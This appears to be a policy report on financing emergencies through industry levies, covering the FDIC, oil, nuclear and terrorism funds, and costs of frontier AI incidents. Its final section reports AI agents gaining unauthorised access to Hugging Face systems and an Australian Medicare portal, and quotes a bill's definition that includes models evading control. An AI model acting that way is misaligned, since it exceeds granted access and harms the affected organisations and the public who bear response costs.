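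In 2023 the interest became part of the dispute. Huther, an economist at the American Bankers Association, estimated that the Federal Reserve received about $6 billion in interest on its loans that year, at a rate one percentage point above its normal lending rate. He estimated that borrowing through the FDIC's usual channels would have saved about $1 billion, and that spending the Fund's own money first and borrowing the rest would have saved $2.5 billion.

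The smaller figure is more convincing. Huther reached $2.5 billion by treating the return of less than 3% that the Fund was earning on its Treasury securities as the cost of selling them. But rates had risen since the Fund bought them. A bond that will pay $103 in a year sells for about $98 today if the market rate is 5%, so selling it to raise cash costs about 5%, not 3%. Still, his complaint that the agencies had not explained why they chose the more expensive loan seems fair. He suggested that the standoff over the federal debt limit that spring might have played a part. If so, even a government that can normally borrow quickly may not be free to choose its lender in an emergency.

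### A fund that starts empty

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the FDIC wind up a large financial company whose bankruptcy would threaten the financial system. Congress chose to collect the money for this afterward. The FDIC uses the Orderly Liquidation Fund, a separate Treasury account that collects nothing in advance. It borrows from the Treasury when it needs money and repays the loan from the company's assets. If these are not enough, it must charge others.

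Under the U.S. Code, the FDIC can borrow up to 10% of the failed company's total assets in the first 30 days, or $50 billion for a company with $500 billion in assets. After that, or sooner if the FDIC has finished valuing the assets, it can borrow up to 90% of the fair value of the assets available for repayment, but only after agreeing on a repayment plan with the Treasury. If those assets were worth $400 billion, the limit would be $360 billion. The interest rate must exceed the average rate on corporate debt of similar length, so taxpayers earn something for the risk.

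If the FDIC needs an assessment to repay a Treasury loan, it must collect the money within five years of the loan, unless the Treasury Secretary agrees that meeting the deadline would seriously harm the financial system. It must first charge creditors who received more than an ordinary liquidation would have paid them. For example, if the FDIC paid a creditor $95 million and a liquidation would have paid $60 million, the creditor owes $35 million. Payments that keep essential operations running are exempt. Charging these creditors first follows the benefit principle more closely than the 2023 assessment did, because that assessment could not charge the depositors whose money the FDIC had saved.

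The remaining cost falls on financial companies with at least $50 billion in assets and on certain others that the Federal Reserve supervises. Larger and riskier companies pay higher rates. The FDIC must also consider how much each company benefited and whether risks it took in the previous ten years contributed to the failure. Rates should be higher when economic conditions are better.

That last rule conflicts with the wish to protect taxpayers quickly. In its review, the Treasury Department (2018) recommended collecting any assessment as soon as reasonably possible, well before the five-year deadline. It also recommended short loans at premium rates, backed by good collateral. Collecting a $20 billion shortfall in one year instead of five would shorten the public's exposure, but the surviving firms would owe $20 billion that year, possibly during a recession, instead of $4 billion.

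Banking and Finance Law Daily (2018) reported that Jeb Hensarling, then chair of the House Financial Services Committee, objected that borrowing from the Treasury was a bailout even if the loans were always repaid. His objection has some merit, because the failed company would receive money that private lenders would not provide. But a secured loan at a premium rate is much less generous than a gift, and the system aims to leave losses with shareholders and creditors. The FDIC does not appear to have used the fund yet, so nobody knows how easily it could collect an assessment.

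Congress came close to choosing advance collection. In December 2009 the House passed a bill that would have charged large financial firms to build a fund of up to $150 billion, and the Senate's original bill included a $50 billion fund. Bair, the FDIC's chair, supported collecting in advance because firms that later failed would have contributed and survivors would not have to pay the whole cost in a crisis. Opponents called it a bailout fund, and in May 2010 the Senate voted 93 to 5 to remove it. The replacement, however, relied on a public loan and charged the failed firm no levy.

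The same law changed how the FDIC would finance another guarantee of bank debt like the one in 2008. The FDIC would borrow from the Treasury and repay the loan with interest from participants' fees, and it could not borrow from the Deposit Insurance Fund, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the provision. If the fees fell short, the FDIC would charge participants a special assessment to cover the difference, so a small bank that stayed out would no longer have to cover other firms' defaults.

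### A fund that starts full

The European Union chose to collect in advance. Its Single Resolution Fund helps to wind up or restructure failing banks in 21 countries, and banks had to build it up to at least 1% of insured deposits. The Single Resolution Board, which manages the fund, reported the following collections for three of the years in which banks were building it up:

| Year | Collected from banks | Institutions paying | Average payment |
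|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | €6.6 billion | 3,512 | €1.9 million |
| 2018 | €7.5 billion | 3,315 | €2.3 million |
| 2023 | €11.3 billion | 2,777 | €4.1 million |

Banks' 2023 payments brought the Single Resolution Fund to €77.6 billion, according to the Single Resolution Board's *Single Resolution Fund grows by €11.3 billion to reach €77.6 billion*. Banks have paid nothing in the three years since, but the fund grew from €80 billion to over €81 billion during 2025, presumably from investment income. The Board still collects data from banks each year so that it can calculate a new levy if needed.

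This fund could easily have covered a loss the size of the one on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. But its €81 billion is less than half of what the Federal Reserve lent in 2023, so it could not have replaced that lending. Even a full fund may therefore need a government lender. EU governments agreed in principle in 2013 to add a public backstop, but a treaty to provide another €68 billion was still not in force in February 2024, Nordot reported.

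Reaching the target also creates a problem that American banks had before 2006. When banks stop paying, the levy gives them no reason to reduce risk, and a new bank can benefit from a fund that its competitors paid for. A small permanent charge would avoid this, but the fund would then grow beyond its target unless the government returned some of the money.

To discourage recklessness, the EU limits access to the fund. A&O Shearman's *SRB will not impose SRF levies on banks for 2026* (2026) explains that the Board can use it only after other options, such as making shareholders and creditors absorb losses. EU law generally requires them to absorb losses of at least 8% of a bank's liabilities before the fund contributes. At a bank with €100 billion of liabilities, they would lose at least €8 billion first. This gives investors good reason to watch the bank, however much money the fund holds.

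### Sending the bill years later

The United States has also tried to charge the financial industry long after a rescue without giving any agency the power to collect. Section 134 of the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, which created TARP, required a report on the programme's gains and losses after five years. If the programme had lost money, the President had to send Congress a proposal to recover the shortfall from the financial industry.

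The clause set no rate and did not say which firms would pay. It required the President to propose a levy but could not require a later Congress to pass one. Section 13(c)(4)(G), by contrast, allowed the FDIC to bill banks after the 2023 failures without returning to Congress.

President Obama proposed the Financial Crisis Responsibility Fee in January 2010, before the five years had passed. Financial firms with more than $50 billion in assets would have paid an annual charge of 0.15% on certain liabilities, excluding core capital and the deposits on which banks already paid insurance premiums. A bank with $1 trillion in assets, $80 billion of core capital and $420 billion of such deposits would have paid $750 million a year. The White House expected the fee to raise about $90 billion over ten years and to continue until it had covered TARP's cost, then estimated at $117 billion.

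Congress never enacted the fee, although the administration proposed versions of it for several more years. The case for it weakened as TARP's estimated cost fell, eventually to about $31 billion. The government recovered more from its TARP investments in banks than it had put in, while help for car companies and struggling homeowners lost money. Banks could therefore argue that they had repaid their share and that the fee would make them pay for others. Supporters could reply that banks had also gained from the stability the whole programme provided, but that benefit was much harder to measure than a repaid loan.

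In June 2010 the negotiators finishing the Dodd-Frank Act agreed to a smaller levy, which would have charged large financial firms up to $19 billion to cover the law's cost. They dropped it within days because they needed the votes of senators who opposed it. Instead, among other changes, they raised the minimum size of the Deposit Insurance Fund from 1.15% to 1.35% of insured deposits and required the FDIC to shield smaller banks from the cost of the increase.

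The FDIC already had the power to collect that money. From the third quarter of 2016, it added a surcharge to the premiums of large banks, at 4.5 basis points a year on the part of their assessment base above $10 billion. A bank with a base of $110 billion paid an extra $45 million a year. Congress had rejected a new levy on these firms, but it could still raise what they paid through the premiums the FDIC charged them every quarter.

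## Industry funds for accidents outside banking

When a bank fails, the losses are financial, appear in its own records, and fall mostly on people who chose to deal with it. An oil spill or a reactor accident harms people who had no contract with the firm, such as fishermen and families downwind, and responders have to start spending before anyone knows how much those people have lost. But the firm that caused the accident is often still in business, so the government can seek payment from it before charging the rest of its industry.

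Congress and the states have created several levies to pay for emergencies outside banking. Oil companies, chemical makers and nuclear operators pay for accidents and pollution. Two other schemes apply to insurers, one covering terrorist attacks and the other covering insurers that fail while still owing money to accident victims.

### The per-barrel tax for oil spills

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. Congress then passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which lets the government use the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund to clean up oil spills and pay claims from people they harm. The Coast Guard runs the fund and can spend up to $150 million a year from it without a new vote in Congress, so responders do not have to wait for a court to decide who is liable.

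An excise tax on domestic crude oil and imported petroleum products supplied most of the money. At the latest rate of 9 cents a barrel, a refinery that took in 200,000 barrels a day paid $18,000 a day, or about $6.6 million a year. Refiners and importers usually pass the tax on to their customers, according to Argus Media's *US Congress allows oil spill tax to expire*. A barrel holds 42 gallons, so the tax comes to about a fifth of a cent a gallon.

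The government then recovers what it spent from the spiller and puts the money back into the fund. The spiller is liable for cleanup costs, damage to natural resources and certain economic losses, up to a legal limit. It can lose the protection of that limit, for example through gross negligence. If the limit is $100 million and the spill costs $160 million, the spiller pays $100 million and the fund pays $60 million. A spiller that has already paid the full $160 million can claim $60 million back from the fund.

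The fund can spend no more than $1.5 billion on any one spill, far less than the worst spills can cost. In 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig released more than 100 million gallons into the Gulf of Mexico. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), BP and the other responsible companies paid about $67 billion, in 2018 dollars. They paid directly, so these costs did not count towards the fund's limit. If a smaller company had caused the same spill and gone bankrupt after paying $5 billion, the fund could have covered only $1.5 billion of the remaining $62 billion.

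Congress has let the tax expire four times, at the end of 1994, 2017, 2018 and 2025. The first gap lasted until 2006, when the fund's balance had fallen to $485 million. In 2026 the only tax on a barrel of oil is 18 cents for Superfund, the programme for hazardous waste sites, according to the US tax agency, the IRS (2026). An opinion piece on Common Dreams called the latest lapse a tax break for the oil industry that exposes the country to unnecessary risk.

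The fund can cover its costs without the tax in an ordinary year. It held $9.6 billion at the end of the 2024 fiscal year and earned $362 million in interest that year, more than its recent spending. The better criticism of the tax is that, while it was in force, it exempted cargo ships and oil from oil sands, even though the fund pays for spills involving both.

### Superfund and polluters that have disappeared

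The pollution at a hazardous waste site may be decades old and the companies that caused it long gone. Congress created Superfund in 1980 to clean up such sites when the government could not make the responsible parties pay, according to the law firm Taft's *Reinstated Superfund Excise Tax Now in Effect*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first looks for the site's owners and the firms that sent waste there. If the damage cannot be divided among several polluters and only one is still solvent, a court can make that one pay for everything. The fund pays when no solvent party is left.

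The levy falls on the oil industry and on makers and importers of 42 chemicals, whether or not they ever polluted anything. A refiner founded in 2015 pays the same 18 cents a barrel as one that dumped waste in the 1960s. These taxes charge an industry for what some of its former members did. People often defend them on the principle that the polluter should pay, which describes the lawsuits better.

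Long-term cleanups have no fixed spending limit, so the practical limit is the money available. EPA (2025) reported committing $1.032 billion in the 2023 fiscal year and starting new cleanup projects at 22 sites.

For much of its history Superfund ran mainly on general taxation. Its dedicated taxes expired in 1995. The programme had spent the last of the receipts by the end of the 2003 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Superfund Tax Legislation in the 117th Congress* (2021). From then on the Treasury covered most of its budget, which was roughly $1.2 billion a year by the time the taxes returned. Fines, interest and money recovered from polluters supplied the rest.

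Congress restored the chemical tax from July 2022, at twice its 1995 rates, and the petroleum tax from January 2023, at 16.4 cents a barrel instead of 9.7. It also allowed EPA to spend each year's receipts the following year without a separate appropriation. The restored taxes have raised less than the government forecast, according to E&E News' *Superfund tax shortfall*. Superfund still had $1.2 billion of tax revenue and $538 million of appropriations for the 2024 fiscal year. One critic told E&E News that EPA's real problem was failing to spend the money it had, since its uncommitted balance was heading for $6 billion.

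According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the chemical tax will expire again at the end of 2031, while the petroleum tax has no end date. This difference may matter more than the rates, because the original taxes expired when Congress didn't renew them, but Congress would have to pass a law to end the petroleum tax.

### Nuclear operators as each other's insurers

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes the operator of a nuclear plant responsible for all damage an accident does to the public, but caps what it can owe. After a severe release, the operator must give up most of its legal defences, so victims do not have to prove which supplier or contractor was to blame.

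The money comes in two layers. Each site carries $500 million of private liability insurance, which cost an average of about $1.5 million in 2025, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the reactors. If damage exceeds $500 million, every operator of a large reactor pays an equal share of the excess for each reactor it runs, up to about $158 million per reactor. The industry calls these payments retrospective premiums because operators owe nothing until an accident happens. A 5% surcharge can raise the maximum to $165.9 million. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers come to about $16.3 billion, including the surcharge.

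An accident that did $3 billion of damage would leave $2.5 billion for the operators to share, or about $26.3 million per reactor. Operators owe at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so they would pay the last $1.6 million a year later. The limit protects operators from a sudden bill but could delay compensation. If an accident used up the whole second layer, the operators would need more than six years to pay in full, at a combined $2.3 billion a year.

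This is a special assessment whose maximum the payers know in advance, and the NRC checks every year that they can pay it. Under federal regulations in the eCFR, an operator can show this with a bond, a letter of credit, government securities held in escrow, or accounts showing it could raise the cash within three months. If an operator fails to pay, the NRC may pay on its behalf and take a claim on all its property. An operator that could repay the NRC but refuses can lose its licence. The other operators do not have to cover the missing share.

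The scheme is much less demanding of the operator at fault. The insurance on its site pays first, but for damage above $500 million the operator owes no more per reactor than any other operator. After a $10 billion accident, an operator at fault with one reactor would owe the public $100 million, the same as any other owner of one reactor. The operator at fault also needs at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance to clean up its own site, a rule the NRC added after the Three Mile Island accident.

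Charging per reactor is simple, but it ignores how dangerous each reactor is. A plant with six small reactors of 120 megawatts each would count as a single reactor and owe at most $165.9 million instead of $995.6 million. Reactors below 100 megawatts are not part of the shared layer. For these reactors, the government pays damages above the operator's insurance, up to a total of $560 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

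The largest use of the scheme came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Private insurers had $140 million available and paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. No accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how smoothly the operators would pay.

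### Public money first for terrorism losses

Before September 2001, commercial insurance policies normally covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks of 11 September cost insurers about $60 billion in today's money, and many then stopped offering this cover. Lenders often require buildings to be insured, so officials feared that construction would stall. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and commits the government to sharing large losses.

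Insurers pay nothing for this promise beforehand. After an attack, the Treasury Secretary must certify it, which requires at least $5 million of insured losses, and insured losses for the year must exceed $200 million. Each insurer first bears losses up to 20% of its premiums in the lines the programme covers. The Treasury reimburses 80% of the rest, until total insured losses for the year reach $100 billion.

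The Treasury recovers its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies, including policies from insurers that had no losses. Suppose an attack costs one insurer $10 billion, and that insurer collects $10 billion a year in premiums. The insurer bears the first $2 billion and 20% of the remaining $8 billion, or $3.6 billion in all. The Treasury pays the other $6.4 billion and must by law collect 140% of that amount, or $8.96 billion. Spread over the $314.1 billion of premiums in the covered lines in 2024, the surcharge would add about $2,850 to a business's $100,000 policy. The FDIC, by contrast, has to set its special assessments to recover the amount of the loss.

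The duty to collect is weaker after a very large attack. It applies only up to a threshold, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) puts at about $53.3 billion for 2025, minus whatever insurers have borne themselves. If an attack cost $100 billion and insurers bore $40 billion, the Treasury would pay the other $60 billion but would have to recover only $18.6 billion, which is 140% of the $13.3 billion gap between insurers' losses and the threshold. The Secretary could choose to recover the rest of the $60 billion beyond that gap, or $46.7 billion, but only through a surcharge of at most 3%. The surcharge would raise about $9.4 billion a year, so recovery would take about five years. A later Secretary could decide against it, leaving taxpayers to bear the cost.

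The Treasury has never certified an attack, so the surcharge remains untested. Critics point out that insurers collected $68.3 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2023 while the government charged nothing for its backing. That overstates the subsidy, because insurers would bear heavy losses before receiving any public money. GAO found that every renewal through 2015 reduced the government's exposure, partly by raising the insurers' deductible from 7% of premiums in 2003 to 20% in 2020. It also warned that ending the programme could seriously disrupt the insurance market.

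Congress designed the federal terrorism insurance programme to last three years and has extended it four times, once after a 12-day lapse in January 2015. It now runs to the end of 2027. Hemenway (2026) reported in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* that the Senate had voted on 28 September 2026 to extend it to 2034, but that the House had passed a different bill in June and the two chambers still had to agree on one text. Neither chamber has settled whether the programme suits attacks that do no physical damage. In *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, the actuary Cameron Hermann questions whether the certification rules could work for a catastrophic cyberattack, since Congress wrote them with physical terrorism in mind.

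### Solvent insurers paying for failed ones

When an insurance company fails, people with accident claims against its customers may go unpaid. Every state therefore has guaranty associations, which pay a failed insurer's claims up to a limit, often $300,000 for a property or liability claim. The associations collect what they can from the failed company's assets and charge the rest to other insurers in the state, in proportion to their premiums.

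Suppose a failed insurer owes $500 million in a state and its assets bring in $300 million. If the other insurers collect $20 billion of premiums there, a charge of 1% covers the remaining $200 million, and an insurer with $400 million of premiums owes $4 million. Most states limit the charge to 1% or 2% of premiums a year, so a bigger failure takes several years to pay off.

Shared residual liability is economists' term for a rule that makes other firms cover what the responsible firm cannot pay. The guaranty associations are the clearest example among the five schemes, because other insurers pay only what remains after the failed firm's own money has run out. James Bohn and Brian Hall contrast them with deposit insurance in *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers*. The associations have no standing fund and charge insurers only after a failure, and the states, not the federal government,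 run them.

The associations were handling insurer failures regularly by the 1980s. An average of six property and liability insurers failed each year in the 1970s, and 23 failed in 1989, according to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. Cato also noted that some states let insurers subtract these charges from their state premium taxes over several years. If the insurer that owed $4 million could deduct a fifth of it each year for five years, it would lose only the interest, and the state's taxpayers would cover the $4 million.

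### The five schemes compared

The table gives the main terms of each levy, including who pays first, before the levy is used. Oil spills are an exception because the fund can pay at once and recover the money later.

| Scheme | Who pays the levy | Base | Trigger | Ceiling | Who pays first | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund | Refiners and importers | Barrels of oil, at 9 cents until the end of 2025 | An oil spill | $1.5 billion per spill | The fund or the spiller, with recovery from the spiller up to its liability limit | Deepwater Horizon, where BP and others paid about $67 billion directly |
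| Superfund | Chemical and oil companies | 42 chemicals, and barrels of oil at 18 cents in 2026 | A hazardous site whose polluters cannot be made to pay | The money available | The polluters, if any are solvent | $1.032 billion in fiscal 2023 |
| Price-Anderson Act | Operators of large reactors | Number of reactors | Damage above $500 million | $165.9 million per reactor, $16.3 billion in all | The site's private insurance | Three Mile Island, $71 million, all from private insurance |
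| Terrorism Risk Insurance Act | Businesses that buy insurance | Premiums | A certified attack and $200 million of losses in a year | $100 billion of insured losses a year | The insurers, up to their deductibles | None |
| State guaranty associations | Solvent insurers in the state | Premiums in the state | An insurer's insolvency | Usually 1% or 2% of premiums a year | The failed insurer's assets | 23 property and liability insurers failed in 1989 |

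None of the five bases rises with the danger a payer poses. Careful and careless refiners paid the same 9 cents, and an operator with an excellent record owes as much per reactor as one with a poor record. So the incentive to be careful has to come from the claim on the responsible firm or from the other payers.

### Do shared bills make firms police each other?

Supporters of shared liability often argue that firms have a reason to prevent each other's mistakes if they must pay for them. Firms may also know better than a regulator which of their rivals are cutting corners.

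Sharing the bill for accidents may not give each firm enough reason to police the others. Suppose that checking on a careless nuclear operator would cost $5 million and reduce the industry's expected shared loss by $100 million. The check would be well worth it for the industry as a whole, but the owner of one reactor out of 95 would save only about $1.05 million, so it would rather leave the checking to someone else. A shared bill leads firms to police each other only if they also share the cost of policing and give each other access.

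In 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund directly. It inspects plants and sets standards for running them. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes INPO's annual meeting of the industry's top executives. In a closed session, the chief executives see all the plants ranked from best to worst, so those at the bottom are exposed to peers who understand what the ranking means.

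Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on well over 100 interviews to argue that self-regulation through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had transformed a badly run nuclear industry. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* also judges INPO a success. It credits INPO's contact with workers, managers and senior executives at each company, as well as habits borrowed from the nuclear navy. INPO's first chief executive was a retired admiral.

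But there are good reasons to doubt that the shared bill motivated the operators. The federal rule requiring them to prove that they could pay retrospective premiums dates from January 1977, yet they founded INPO more than two years later, only after the accident. They paid nothing under the shared layer for the accident, because private insurance covered all the claims.

Reactor operators probably feared mainly how the public and the regulator would react to another accident. A reactor that sells 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year at 5 cents each earns $400 million. If an accident elsewhere led the government to close every plant for six months, the reactor's owner would lose $200 million in sales, more than the largest retrospective premium it could owe. An accident at one plant can therefore hurt every operator, whether or not they share liability for the damage.

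Tougher regulation may also explain much of the improvement. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to the anti-nuclear protest movements and to the new rules and stricter enforcement that followed the accident. INPO and the stricter enforcement began together, so their effects are hard to separate. INPO probably also worked better because the NRC could close a plant that ignored INPO's advice.

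The evidence from insurance is closer to a real test, because who pays when an insurer fails differs from state to state. Where insurers can deduct guaranty charges from their taxes, taxpayers bear most of the cost, and insurers have little reason to care how their rivals behave. Elsewhere, the surviving insurers bear it. Brewer, Mondschean and Strahan (1997) used this difference in *The Role of Monitoring in Reducing the Moral Hazard Problem* and found that life insurers held portfolios with lower overall stock market risk in states where taxpayers did not pay for failures.

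This would be expected if insurers, or the regulators they lobby, watched weak firms more closely when the insurers' own money was at stake. But Brewer and colleagues inferred this monitoring from their results, and states that refuse tax deductions may also supervise insurers more strictly for other reasons. The less risky insurers also held more risky assets and more capital to absorb losses, much as European banks did under their levies.

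Guaranty associations can also encourage insurers to take risks. Bohn and Hall pointed out that an insurer collects premiums long before it pays claims, so selling a policy is a way of borrowing from the customer. An insurer close to failure could sell $100 million of liability policies whose claims will arrive over the next ten years, and gamble with the cash in the meantime. Its customers would not demand a lower price for the risk that it will fail, because the association would pay their claims. *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers* concludes that even very risky insurers can borrow this way at rates that ignore their risk of default. The NBER's summary of the research, *State Guaranty Funds Encourage Insurers to Take Excessive Risks*, suggests that insurers at or near insolvency are especially prone to borrowing this way.

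A rival can see that a weak insurer is selling suspiciously cheap policies, but it cannot inspect the insurer's books or order it to stop. INPO can at least send inspectors and shame a chief executive. Sharing the cost of failures gives firms a motive to monitor each other, but this seems to achieve little unless somebody also has access to the weak firm and the power to act on what they find.

### Whether the nuclear cap is a subsidy

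Price-Anderson limits what an accident can cost the nuclear industry, and critics regard the limit as a subsidy. Regulation (2002), a Cato Institute magazine, counted the act among largely hidden subsidies worth tens or perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. The environmental law blog Legal Planet (2016) objected that Congress had never withdrawn help it meant for a new industry in the 1950s.

The critics are right that the cap has a value, which is the difference between what an operator would pay to insure against every possible accident and what it pays to insure up to the limit. Its size depends almost entirely on the odds of a disaster. Suppose the worst accident would do $100 billion of damage, of which the industry would pay $16.3 billion. If the chance of that accident is 1 in 100,000 per reactor each year, not having to cover the other $83.7 billion is worth about $840,000 a year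 per reactor. If the chance is 1 in 3,000, it is worth about $28 million.

Published estimates of the subsidy differ about as widely. Grist quotes a figure of roughly $30 million per reactor per year, in 1991 dollars, attributed to the US Energy Information Administration. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the subsidy was probably less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant. For the reactor that earns $400 million a year, 1% would be about $4 million. Severe accidents are too rare to estimate their odds reliably from experience, so the smaller figure is not clearly more accurate.

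The defence of the cap is that it comes with a guarantee of payment. Without Price-Anderson, an operator would in theory be liable for all the damage, but a company worth $10 billion cannot pay $100 billion. It would run out of money long before it had paid the industry's present limit of $16.3 billion, and victims would have to claim in bankruptcy court. In return for the cap, they can count on payment up to that limit. This is a strong argument for the shared layer, but it does not explain why the ceiling should be $165.9 million per reactor rather than twice that. Large owners could probably afford more if the payments were spread over enough years.

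Damage above the Price-Anderson Act's liability cap falls on the victims or on taxpayers. The 2011 Fukushima disaster involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculated that a similar accident at one American site would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, which would leave at least $42 billion uncovered. The act commits Congress to consider further compensation but does not specify where the money would come from. In 2024 Congress extended the act's authority to cover new reactors through 2065.

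## What governments would pay for in a frontier AI emergency

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for oil spills, and a guaranty association pays the claims of a failed insurer. A levy can recover a cost only if officials can define and measure it, and nobody has settled what a fund for frontier AI would pay for. An emergency could be an epidemic, a blackout or the bankruptcy of a company that trains AI models, and the government would spend money on different things in each case.

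### What would count as an emergency

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to regulate frontier developers, contains a usable definition. Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in at least one of these ways:

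- The model gives someone help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

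Under this definition, an emergency is harm of that size that has happened or is about to. It would be an emergency if extremists used a model's help to grow a pathogen and 300 people became seriously ill, even with no property damage. An unsupervised AI agent's attack on a power company would qualify if it destroyed $3 billion of equipment, but not if it did $400 million of damage and injured no one. A $200 billion fall in a developer's share price would not qualify, because the bill excludes lost equity value from property damage. The bill counts damage to intangible property, which probably covers destroyed data, but its definition of property does not mention lost income. Lost income could be the largest cost of a cyberattack that shuts businesses for weeks.

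Governments will also have to respond to incidents far below these thresholds. The bill would require developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model, whatever the damage, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

### Four kinds of public cost

The government's spending in an emergency could take four forms. The amounts in the table are invented.

| Public cost | Example | How well officials can measure it |
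|---|---|---|
| Response | 400 investigators, cyber defenders and doctors work for 60 days at $1,500 a day each, which costs $36 million | Well, from payrolls and invoices |
| Repair and compensation for victims | An attack does $3 billion of damage, insurers pay $2 billion and the government pays the rest | Fairly well for property, badly for death and illness |
| Payments after an order to stop a model | The government reimburses a developer and its customers for 45 days without the model | Badly, because officials have to guess what they would have earned |
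| Loans and guarantees | The government guarantees $50 billion of an AI company's debt, the company defaults, and its assets repay 60%, so the government loses $20 billion | Well, but perhaps only years later |

Only the loans and guarantees resemble what the FDIC paid for in 2023. The FDIC could lose no more than the two failed banks owed, and it could sell their assets. A government that treats the sick or rebuilds a power station gets no assets to sell, only a legal claim against whoever was responsible. The size of the firm does not limit the damage either, since a small company's model could contribute to an epidemic.

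### Who paid for the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September the Australian government disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access in June to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Neither incident came close to the bill's thresholds, but someone had to pay to investigate and clean up after both.

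OpenAI's review is the only part with a published cost. By early August the company had used 3 million hours of computing on its specialised AI chips to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Three infrastructure experts valued that at $4 million to $15 million, and probably about $7 million (Forlini, 2026, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*). The review later grew to 50 petabytes of records, and by October it was costing more than $500,000 a day (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day*), or about $180 million a year at that rate. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations (Kitson, 2026, *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*).

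These figures are uncertain. As Forlini pointed out, OpenAI may have moved computing power from its research instead of buying more. The lost research is still a cost, but an auditor would struggle to price it. OpenAI also reportedly sells computing at a 70% margin, so work that cost it $7 million would cost a customer about $23 million. If a levy gave developers credit for their own cleanup, officials would have to decide whether to use OpenAI's cost or the customer's price.

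Hugging Face did its own analysis and containment. It used an openly available model on its own machines to review more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, according to Jacobs, in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. Instead of suing, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for developers and researchers to build cybersecurity tools, so the sum does not measure what the incident cost his company. OpenAI had not agreed by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*.

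Taxpayers funded the rest of the work. Someone told the FBI about the Hugging Face breach before OpenAI noticed it, according to people cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Attorneys general from several states then questioned the company in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026).

The Australian response was larger. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, checked OpenAI's warning, tested the portal and strengthened its defences, with analysts working overnight, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation with the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that a minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected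 platform because the portal was an old system.

No government appears to have published what its response to either incident cost. The Australian figure is probably small, since the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". If 40 officials had spent 90 days on it at A$1,200 a day, the cost would have been about A$4.3 million, but most of them would have been paid the same salaries anyway. If the extra spending on overtime and contractors came to A$500,000, a levy could reasonably recover either that amount or the full A$4.3 million, depending on whether it was meant to cover the work that officials put off.

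Australia had good reason to replace its ageing portal before any AI agent reached it, so charging AI developers for the whole move to the new platform would make them pay for an overdue improvement. The FDIC faced a similar question when it separated the cost of the 2023 rescue from losses that the two failures would have caused anyway. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also wanted the investigation to establish why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). If part of the cost came from weak public security, developers could fairly object to paying all of it.

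OpenAI made the response harder by waiting until 10 September to notify the Australian government of a breach it had found in August. It later apologised (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

Governments would pay some response costs before any emergency. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers report incidents to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then coordinate containment, investigate the cause and require developers to improve their security. An agency with 200 staff costing $250,000 each would need $50 million a year, even in years without an emergency. A charge that recovers the cost of a particular emergency could not fund the agency in those years.

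### Victims and stopped models

For damaged buildings and equipment, the government can add up repair bills and subtract what insurers and the developer have paid. Deaths are harder to price. Suppose an attack kills 500 people. If the government pays each family $2 million, the cost is $1 billion. If officials value each life at $13 million, roughly the figure the US Department of Transportation uses to judge safety rules, the harm is $6.5 billion. The payment is a public cost that a levy could recover, while the larger figure measures a loss that falls mostly on the families. In an epidemic, officials would also have to decide which patients caught the disease because of the model and how much it had contributed.

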